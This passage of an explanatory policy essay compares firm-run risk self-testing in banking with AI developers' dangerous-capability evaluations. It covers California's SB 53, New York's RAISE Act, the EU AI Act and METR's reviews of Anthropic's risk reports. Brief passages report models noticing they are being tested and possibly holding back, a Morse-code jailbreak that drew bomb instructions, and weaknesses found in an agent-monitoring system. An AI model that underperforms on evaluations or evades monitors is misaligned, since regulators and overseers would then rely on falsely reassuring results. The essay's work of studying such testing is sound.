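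In *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) collected reports from 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe for 2002 to 2013. With about 63 trading days in a quarter, an accurate model would average 0.63 breaches per quarter. The banks' overall average of 0.54 was close to that, but it masked the models' failures within shorter periods. The average was 0.09 from 2002 to 2006 and 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009.

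A sudden crisis can cause breaches even when a bank models its risks honestly, so the researchers compared banks within the same quarter and each bank with its own average. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter. Banks therefore understated their risks most when they had the least capital to absorb losses.

Regulators already had a penalty for this. They multiplied a bank's ten-day value at risk by 3 to set its required capital, and raised the multiplier to as much as 4 if the bank had too many breaches in a year. The penalty was weaker than it sounds. Suppose a bank's true one-day value at risk is $100 million, which scales to about $316 million over ten days:

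| Reported one-day value at risk | Multiplier | Required capital |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million (accurate) | 3 | $949 million |
| $80 million, before any penalty | 3 | $759 million |
| $80 million, with the maximum penalty | 4 | $1,012 million |

Reporting $80 million immediately saves the bank $190 million in required capital. Even the maximum penalty would later require only $63 million more than an honest report. If daily results follow a bell curve, the bank would expect about eight breaches a year instead of two or three, too few to trigger the maximum penalty. A bank that is short of capital today may accept the risk of a higher requirement later.

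The multiplier stays at 3 for up to four breaches a year. Banks just above that limit had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it. Begley and colleagues argue that a bank below the limit still has a penalty to avoid, while a bank above it has already incurred much of it. The comparison is fair only if banks on either side of the limit have equally good models, but a bank with five breaches may have a worse model than one with four.

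A bank can also reduce its reported risk by choosing among accepted methods. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that reported risk varied systematically with the simulation method, the holding period and the amount of historical data used. They also found that banks with low capital, which have a clear motive to report less risk, chose less conservative methods.

Even when banks checked their models against real losses, they had some choice in how to measure those losses. Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson (2010) found that most banks tested their trading models against profit figures that included fees and commissions, which value at risk does not cover. If a bank with a value at risk of $100 million loses $102 million on its holdings but earns $5 million in fees, its recorded loss is $97 million and the test shows no breach. A regulator that requires firms to compare their models with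 real outcomes therefore also has to specify how to measure those outcomes.

### What bank regulators did next

Regulators still allowed internal models but limited how much banks could gain from them. Behn and colleagues describe three changes in the 2017 package from the Basel Committee, which sets international bank standards.

An "input floor" sets a minimum for the estimated probability of default. If the minimum were 0.1%, a bank that estimated 0.03% would have to use 0.1%. The floor raises estimates for the loans rated safest, where the German estimates were furthest off. The package also specifies in more detail how banks must make their estimates, leaving them fewer methods to choose from.

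An "output floor" limits how far a bank's model can reduce its required capital below the amount set by the standard formula. Suppose the formula requires €100 million and the floor is 75%. A bank whose model gives €50 million must still hold €75 million. Lowering the model's result from €50 million to €40 million would not change the requirement, but lowering it from €90 million to €75 million would reduce the requirement by €15 million. The floor therefore limits how much a bank can gain from a low estimate, but it does not ensure that the estimate is accurate.

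Supervisors also inspected the models more closely. In 2017 the European Central Bank began a review that involved more than 200 on-site examinations and about 100 staff. New York's consumer agency, by contrast, had examined the posted audits of 32 companies in two years.

The changes were slow. In 2021, four years after the agreement, major countries had yet to put the Basel package into effect, and bank lobby groups were resisting it. US banking agencies were still revising capital rules on March 19, 2026, when they proposed changes for banks of all sizes, according to a Columbia Law School blog.

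None of these limits directly raises the penalty for a misleading estimate. Plosser and Santos cite research by the legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, which found that people report their own violations only if the expected punishment for hiding them exceeds the cost of reporting. If a regulator catches half of all cases, the fine has to be more than twice what a firm saves by hiding a bad result. New York's fines are well below that for an employer that withholds a bad audit to avoid a costly lawsuit.

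### The case for internal models

Regulators had good reasons to let banks use their own models. A bank knows its borrowers better than a supervisor does, and a uniform formula doesn't use that knowledge. Firms can also exploit a uniform formula. Under Basel I, loans to solid and struggling companies both required 8% capital, so a bank could replace safe loans with risky ones and earn more interest without holding extra capital. New York's median formula, which can miss a large gap among the top scorers, has a similar weakness.

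The German models that determined capital were slightly better than the others at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who would not, even though their estimates of default risk were too low overall. Banks that adopted the new system increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that did not, and the increase was larger for borrowers with low estimated risk, as regulators had intended. Behn and colleagues did not try to calculate whether the benefits of that lending outweighed the harm from weaker protection against losses.

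They doubt that models written by supervisors would have solved the problem, because banks would adjust their behavior to those models too. They lean toward simpler rules that leave less to the bank's discretion. Alternatively, a supervisor could keep each bank's ranking of borrowers but correct the overall level of its default estimates. If a bank predicted that 2% of its borrowers would default and 3% did, the supervisor could multiply all the bank's estimates by 1.5.

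German banks already had to adjust a model when its estimates did not match actual defaults, but the gap lasted through all five years of the study. Supervisors examined models one at a time, so they had few defaults to judge each one by, and they did not see the interest rates that suggested the banks knew the estimates were wrong. A correction would need to be automatic and use several years of data. Such a correction would be harder to apply to hiring tools, because an employer never learns how well most of the applicants its tool rejected would have done the job.

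## AI developers' own tests for dangerous capabilities: legal duties and outside checks

Companies that build advanced AI use dangerous-capability evaluations to test whether a model could carry out severely harmful acts or give serious help with them. They can't wait for a disaster to find out, whereas a bank supervisor can compare a bank's estimates with the defaults that later occur. California and the European Union now regulate this testing, and New York will from January 2027, but all three mostly let the developer choose the tests and decide which results are too dangerous.

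### The steps of an evaluation

Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, contains an example. A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and risks. This one includes an assessment by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, of how well Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. METR (2026) also published the text on its own website. An evaluation like this has six steps:

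1. The tester names a threat. Here, AI could take over so much AI research that models improve faster than people can check them.
2. The tester picks a proxy task, which is safe to run and resembles part of the threat. One of METR's was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another measured how well the model does open-ended research and writes a report on it.
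3. The tester tries to bring out the most the model can do, which is called elicitation. Anthropic gave METR ten business days of access, with the model's reasoning visible.
4. The tester scores the results, for example by the share of tasks the model completes.
5. The developer compares the evidence with a threshold. Anthropic's policy sets one for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains, a model crosses it under two conditions. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's own work must plausibly be the reason.
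6. The developer decides whether to release the model, add safeguards or keep it in-house.

The fifth step is the hardest because no score on a training contest corresponds to "twice as fast". *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives scores from a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers: 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased system called Model 2. Model 2 did clearly better, but somebody still has to judge how much it would speed up the company's research.

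METR's own tests also played only a small part in its assessment of Mythos 5.1. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, along with background on earlier models.

A dangerous model can look safe if testers make little effort to draw out its abilities. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing a harmful task on each independent attempt. A tester who lets it try once will probably see it fail, but a criminal who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁰). Better tools and instructions could raise the odds further. A test done with little effort is cheaper and gives a more reassuring result, so readers need to know how hard the tester tried.

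A small test may not show whether a model exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 50% and a model completes 8 of 20 tasks, it scores 40%. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 64%, so the model's true success rate could be above the threshold. Models also now often suspect that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that possibility in 96% of cases.

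### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts the heaviest duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. MultiState (2025), a policy-tracking firm, summarizes the law's definition of catastrophic risk as a risk of serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. The law's text limits the definition to foreseeable and material risks from a developer's models (California Legislature, *California SB 53*, 2025).

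The law requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, but doesn't prescribe a test. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how the developer reduces such risks. The developer must review the framework at least once a year.

A large developer releasing a new model must also publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that developers who already put this information in their system cards would comply. For those companies, the law mainly made a voluntary practice mandatory.

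A model can also pose risks before its release, while the company's own staff use it. According to the California Legislature's official digest, large developers must therefore send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The summaries are due every three months by default and are not public.

No test result automatically blocks a release under SB 53. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. If a framework says the company won't release any model that scores above 50% on a certain test, releasing one that scores 60% would break the law. But the company could first raise its limit to 70%, as long as it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days. A company whose framework promises only to "consider" test results would have even more freedom.

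This gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks. The law partly limits that by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though it excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith. The maximum fine is also only 0.2% of $500 million, the revenue threshold for a "large" developer.

An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030. An analysis by the California Assembly lists removing that requirement among the changes that narrowed the bill to address opposition. Another of those changes raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

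### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act went through a similar change. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. She objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

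The December text of New York's RAISE Act would have required each large developer to have an independent third party audit its safety protocols every year and to publish a redacted summary, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amended law instead requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's. Developers must still disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, but this doesn't require them to involve any.

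New York does add a specialist regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules under the RAISE Act, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. The office will also receive developers' safety reports, which the original act would have made available to the attorney general, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It could write rules asking for more detail about tests, such as how many attempts a model got.

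The amendments to New York's RAISE Act cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). Failing to file a required disclosure costs $1,000 a day.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Of the three laws, only the European one directly orders developers to evaluate their models. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Developers must also assess and reduce the systemic risks and report serious incidents.

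These duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of models already on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The EU AI Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the act. Signatories have to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Each company defines its own risk levels and decides which are acceptable, but it has to justify those choices in a report to the AI Office before it releases a model.

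The code also requires signatories to bring in independent evaluators, which neither American law does. It makes exceptions for a model similar to one already shown to be safe and for a developer that can't find a qualified evaluator. The EU's AI Office can also run its own evaluations, so it doesn't have to accept the developer's figures.

| Law | Who picks the test and threshold | Who sees the result | What follows a bad one |
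|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | The developer, in its published framework | The public sees a summary; a state agency gets summaries for internal use | Whatever the developer's framework says; up to $1 million for each violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer, as in California | The public sees a summary; a new state office oversees the reports | Whatever the developer's framework says; up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
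| EU AI Act (in force) | The developer; the code names four risks that signatories must assess | The AI Office; the public may see a summary | The developer must reduce the risk; the Commission can restrict the model or fine up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Federal pre-emption and voluntary access

A federal law could override (pre-empt) both state acts. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order can't repeal a state statute, and as of early December 2026, Congress was not known to have passed a law overriding SB 53 or the RAISE Act. According to the law firm Davis Polk, New York's act lets the new office approve federal rules as an alternative standard, but only for reporting incidents.

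The federal government has its own arrangement for reviewing new models, separate from these laws. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, calls the result a licensing system in practice. It gives the government more power over a release than either state law does, but no published rule specifies which tests a model must pass.

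### How fully developers report their tests

The summer 2025 AI Safety Index is one of several reviews that have scored what developers publish about their models. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, had a panel of experts grade seven companies on 33 indicators. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale harm, and even their reports usually didn't explain how a particular test related to the risk.

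*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each item a company disclosed. The average was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier, partly because the index used new indicators and covered a different set of companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Dangerous-capability tests are only a small part of the index, which also covers topics such as training data and computing power.

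*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel et al., 2025) examines tests for harms such as bias and environmental damage. It compares 186 reports that developers published when they released their models with 183 post-release evaluations. The developers' reports were often sparse and superficial, and their coverage of bias and environmental impact declined over time. Outside evaluators covered bias more thoroughly.

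All three reviews came out before SB 53 took effect, so they provide a baseline for judging whether the law improves reporting. But a high transparency score doesn't mean the tests were good, and the reviewers couldn't count tests that a company ran and never disclosed.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Checking whether a developer's evidence supports its conclusion takes more access than these reviewers had. Anthropic has given METR some of that access, and METR has reviewed parts of two of the company's risk reports.

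The first report, from February 2026, argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had cited a survey of its staff about how they used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer choices too coarse and the framing poor. Its earlier research had also shown that such surveys rarely produce well-calibrated answers. Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". The report also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it.

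METR agreed with the report's conclusion because of evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also notes that the report depended heavily on evidence that Anthropic did not publish. Ordinary readers therefore could not have done the same check.

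The second risk report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August. It says the company has updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons since the previous report. It also contains a review by Claude, the company's own AI, of part of the risk assessment. METR published its reviews of two sections in October and November.

The October review covered misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work "relatively lightweight" because they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers say Anthropic's comments led to small changes but did not alter their conclusions.

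The November review found a more serious problem. The public version of the August report said that AI had sped up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less certain. It gave a central estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

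The wording mattered because Anthropic's threshold is also a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July 15 models covered by the report posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers of the public report did not learn this until November.

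### Measuring the acceleration

METR published the review alongside a much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For the study, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, computing use and staff numbers. They also interviewed about 15 employees. They did not get to try the unreleased models, and according to Brinsa they did not ask to.

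The main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the results:

| Analysis | Current pace compared with earlier pace |
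|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analyzing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment from all its evidence | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The published data can't show whether progress has doubled, because the threshold of 2 falls well inside the range of plausible results.

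The measured speedup also depends on the baseline. Suppose the index now rises by 20 points a year. If it used to rise by 10, the pace has doubled. But if those earlier years were unusually slow and the normal pace was 12 points, it has increased by a factor of only 1.7. METR lists an unusually slow earlier period among the reasons its estimate could be too high. Anthropic's threshold reduces this problem by using the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, but the company still has to choose that period.

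The benchmarks mostly contain well-specified tasks, and Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it's unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work. The benchmarks also don't measure danger directly. A company could be improving its models twice as fast and still have models that pose little risk, so METR could agree with Anthropic about the risk while questioning its statement about the threshold.

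### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

The second half of Anthropic's threshold is met if AI is plausibly the reason for the faster progress. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause.

Staff gave much higher figures for their own work, estimating on average in informal Slack polls that Anthropic's best internal model had sped it up about twelvefold. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the study, shows how it could be consistent with a doubling of the overall pace of progress. If researchers' labor and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better methods, a company whose labor becomes nine times as productive, with the same computing power, finds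 improvements √9 = 3 times as fast. Capabilities also depend on training compute, whose growth did not speed up, so overall progress might only double. Cotra adds that each new improvement is harder to find than the last, so keeping up the faster pace takes a larger boost to labor, perhaps tenfold.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks METR's 80% gives AI too much credit. A company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test has a strong reason to buy more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which:

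software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If labor and experiment compute both double, progress doubles. Doubling labor alone would raise it by only 46%, and the rest comes from compute. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. METR's finding on training compute doesn't address this argument, which is about compute for experiments.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI could get credit for both the productivity and the computing power. Anthropic's threshold separates AI's contribution from growth in compute and other inputs but, as Cotra describes it, requires only that AI is a plausible explanation. That requirement is easy to meet, and Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

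### When Anthropic said it had met its threshold

Anthropic changed its position within about a week. In early November, it wrote in a filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published its study, Anthropic wrote in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

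This is consistent with the company's policy, which counts expected as well as observed acceleration. But it doesn't settle whether the July models had already crossed the threshold, which METR thinks is plausible. An outsider can't check an expectation against data the way METR checked the 1.97 figure.

The timing doesn't prove that METR's study caused the change. Anthropic had been moving toward the same conclusion, and a company preparing to sell shares has its own legal reasons to update a filing.

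### Who decides what the public can check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's study, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could say that a redaction mattered, but it could not describe what had been removed. The redacted material included estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. The published index therefore only partly supports METR's judgment, and METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on that judgment more than they ideally would.

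Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that could "accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help competitors move faster. This is a stronger reason for secrecy than avoiding embarrassment, since publishing the details could increase the risk METR was studying. It is also convenient for the company, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the missing evidence would have helped a competitor.

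A regulator could read the evidence in confidence, as the EU's AI Office can. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises Anthropic for allowing the study and suggests that Congress subpoena the full version.

METR took no payment from Anthropic, only free use of its models, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest but not all of them. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also notes that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. An auditor who wants to keep a client is in a similar position, though METR has less money at stake.

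Anthropic could also narrow the inquiry while it was under way. METR had planned to check how the company divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped that part before METR had reached any conclusion. Neither of the two state laws would have required Anthropic to give METR access or to let it finish.

In a different kind of check, OpenAI let two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, spend three weeks inside the company looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal AI agents. Bot Mutiny reports that they found vulnerabilities in the system as it stood through July 21, 2026. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected the version in use, but METR has not verified the fixes.

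## Which lessons carry over to dangerous-capability testing

No known study has tested AI developers in the way the Gujarat trial tested pollution auditors. Nor has any known study checked developers' predictions of danger against later events, as researchers checked German banks' estimates against defaults. People who write rules for dangerous-capability tests therefore have to borrow lessons from other fields. The table compares these tests with bias tests on five features. "Direct" support comes from AI laws, developers or models, "analogy" from measurements in another field, and "argument" from untested reasoning.

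| Feature of firm-run testing | In dangerous-capability testing | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The firm decides whether the law covers it | Weaker | Direct: the laws use thresholds for computing power and revenue |
| The firm chooses the metric | Stronger | Direct: the laws' wording, and METR's reviews of one developer |
| Key data are missing | Stronger | Direct: testers keep finding capabilities after release |
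| The firm gains from a favorable result | Present, with some pressure the other way | Analogy with pollution audits and banks |
| The regulator can't easily repeat the test | Weaker in principle, but repeating it takes money and skill | Direct on cost, from one inquiry; otherwise argument |

### The five features

A New York employer can exempt itself by deciding that recruiters give a tool's score little weight. An AI developer has less room to do this, because coverage depends mainly on the computing power it used for training and its revenue. Only a few companies come near the thresholds, so a regulator can question each of them. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would also make large developers register every year.

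An undisclosed model would be harder to catch. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest tracking a company's computing power for signs of models its auditors haven't seen. They reserve such checks for the most demanding audits, which they don't consider feasible yet.

Developers have much more freedom than employers to choose the metric. New York City prescribes the impact ratio, whereas California's SB 53 lets a developer pick its own test and threshold and later revise both. METR found that "roughly two" would have been more informative than Anthropic's "less than two", which shows how much can depend on a firm's interpretation of its own threshold. But this is one case, at a company that agreed to an outside review.

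The missing data are also harder to replace. An insurer that lacks race data can survey its customers, but a developer can't observe the attacks that people will attempt with its model next year. A bias audit counts thousands of real decisions, while the harms that dangerous-capability tests look for may be very rare. If a model did something catastrophic once in 100,000 uses, a test of 1,000 uses would have a 99% chance of missing it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability. It cites a model that gave bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, a flaw that researchers discovered only after the model's release.

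Developers have a motive to report reassuring results, which let them release a model sooner and spend less on safeguards. Pollution auditors and banks with a similar motive reported results that were too favorable, so some distortion is likely here too, though its size is unknown. Unlike a factory reporting its pollution, a developer also has a reason to report a high result, because skill at hacking or AI research is a selling point as well as a danger. When Anthropic told investors in November that it had met its own threshold for accelerating research, that was the less reassuring result for safety, but investors may have welcomed it.

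Capability tests should be easier to repeat than hiring audits, which require the applicants' records, because a second tester can give the same model the same tasks. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors need at least "black-box access", which lets them submit their own queries and see the answers but not the model's inner workings. A regulator with that access could rerun many capability tests.

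Investigating a model can be expensive. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models to investigate an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI provided the access for free, and METR worked with a model from the same family as the one involved in the attack. The sum is 0.08% of $500 million, the yearly revenue at which California's heavier duties begin. A developer of that size could easily pay it, but a nonprofit might have to rely on free access from the company it is investigating.

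### Why a low score may reflect the tester

Careless capability testing mostly makes a model look safer than it is, whereas a careless audit of a hiring tool may produce a ratio that is too high or too low. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers evaluate AI, cites the testing group Apollo Research's observation that models which fail without tools often succeed in a better setup. The study argues that if a paper doesn't describe its setup, the paper's claim about a model is really a claim about one test configuration.

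*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines what a tester learns when every attempt to bring out a capability fails. Let q₁ be the chance that one attempt succeeds if the model has the capability, and q₀ the chance that the tester records a success if it doesn't. After n independent attempts that all fail, Bayes' rule gives:

odds that the model has the capability = earlier odds × [(1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

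If q₁ and q₀ are equal, the failures are no evidence at all. Suppose instead that q₀ is zero and that a regulator starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model has the capability. After 20 failures, the regulator's estimate should depend on how good the tester's method is:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds with a capable model (q₁) | Chance that the model has the capability after 20 failures |
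|---|---|
| 1% | 45% |
| 5% | 26% |
| 30% | 0.08% |

To estimate q₁, testers need a "positive control", a reference model that they know has the capability. If a method rarely works on the reference model, its failure on a new model is only weak evidence that the new model lacks the capability. But the first model to reach a new level of danger has no earlier model to serve as a control, so testers would have to estimate q₁ using a milder skill. The control can also mislead testers if the new model detects the test and holds back. For example, a method that worked 30% of the time on the reference model might work only 5% of the time on the new one, so the table's second row would apply instead of the third.

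Developers describe their elicitation effort only loosely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded how well companies justify their elicitation methods against what real attackers could do. One company's framework scored 75% on this point. The company linked its effort to attackers' resources but didn't say what resources it assumed they had.

A rule also has to specify whether a model passes when the test result is uncertain. Cen and Alur compare an audit to a statistical test in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption. Suppose a model counts as dangerous if its true success rate is above 50%. If it succeeds on 8 of 20 tasks, its true rate could be on either side of that threshold, so it passes if models are presumed safe and fails if they are presumed dangerous. If it succeeds on 48 of 120 tasks, the score is still 40%, but the 95% confidence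 interval ends at about 49%, so the model passes under either presumption. Presuming danger therefore gives developers a reason to pay for a larger test, while presuming safety gives them a reason to run a small one.

### Few developers and sensitive results

There are so few frontier developers that a regulator can't learn much from comparing them statistically, but it can inspect each one closely. The small number of developers is a bigger problem for auditors. Brundage and colleagues report that in other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees typically counts as a threat to the firm's independence. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers and earned the same from each would need at least ten clients to stay within a 10% limit. Brundage and colleagues concede that AI may need a higher limit. They also estimate that the specialist nonprofits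 and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff working on such evaluations.

Publishing everything would help in hiring, but a full account of how testers got a model to help with a weapon might help someone else do the same. Brundage and colleagues warn that in biosecurity even the questions and answer keys may be too sensitive to publish. They would give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, regulators, and publish a summary of its scope, conclusions and level of assurance. That is reasonable, but the public can't recalculate the result as it can with a hiring tool's impact ratio.

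### The case for developer-run tests

Letting developers do the testing has good reasons behind it. They can examine a model during training, long before an outsider gets access, and stop the training if something looks wrong. They can also retrain a copy so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, and give it as much computing power as an attacker might have. A skilled insider may also get a higher and more accurate score than an independent tester who barely knows the system.

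Outside auditing is also immature. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed audits of how the parts of AI systems work together. More than 66% of them were only concepts or proposals, and most had no external, independent auditor.

But developers' skill and access justify including them in the testing without making them the only judges of the results. The people who best know how to bring out a capability also know which tests would miss it. Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to work with the company's confidential information but choose their own metrics and methods. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning against relying too much on self-certification. In a more direct example from AI, METR found weaknesses in Anthropic's February evidence that the company's own report had not acknowledged.

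An outside check does not have to delay a release. Under the FRONTIER Act, an outside verifier would report at least every six months, and within seven days of deciding that an earlier favorable finding no longer held. A developer could release a model between reports, but the verifier might then find a problem only after people were using the model.

### Proposals for licensed verifiers

California has created a voluntary version of such checks. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the governor signed the law on September 9, and the state has until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". A verifier may charge the company it assesses market-rate fees, as long as they don't depend on the result. Developers don't have to hire a verifier, but a court may treat an audit as relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm from AI. Xinhua's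 *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that a companion law requires a registry of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from auditing compliance with state law.

The Business Software Alliance (2026), an industry group, called the plan premature. It argued that state approval could favor particular methods before anyone knew which ones worked, and that the bill didn't require verifiers to have a minimum level of experience or independently validated methods. The second objection is strong, because a state label could make a weak auditor look trustworthy, but it is a reason to raise the entry requirements. The group prefers internal risk management and impact assessments, which would let firms judge themselves. OpenAI, one of its members, supported both laws.

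The FRONTIER Act would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire an outside verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't withhold a bad result from the government, as some New York employers appear to have withheld theirs from the public. The department could read the full report, review what the developer had redacted from the public version, and order another assessment to "reproduce or validate" the findings. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) dates the proposal to July 23. No later action was known as of early December 2026. A bill on the New York State Senate's website would also have that state accredit verifiers, under rules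 due by July 2028.

The developer would still choose and pay its verifier. Brundage and colleagues say banning fees that depend on the result isn't enough, because an auditor may still hope for repeat business. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) compares this to banks paying credit rating agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

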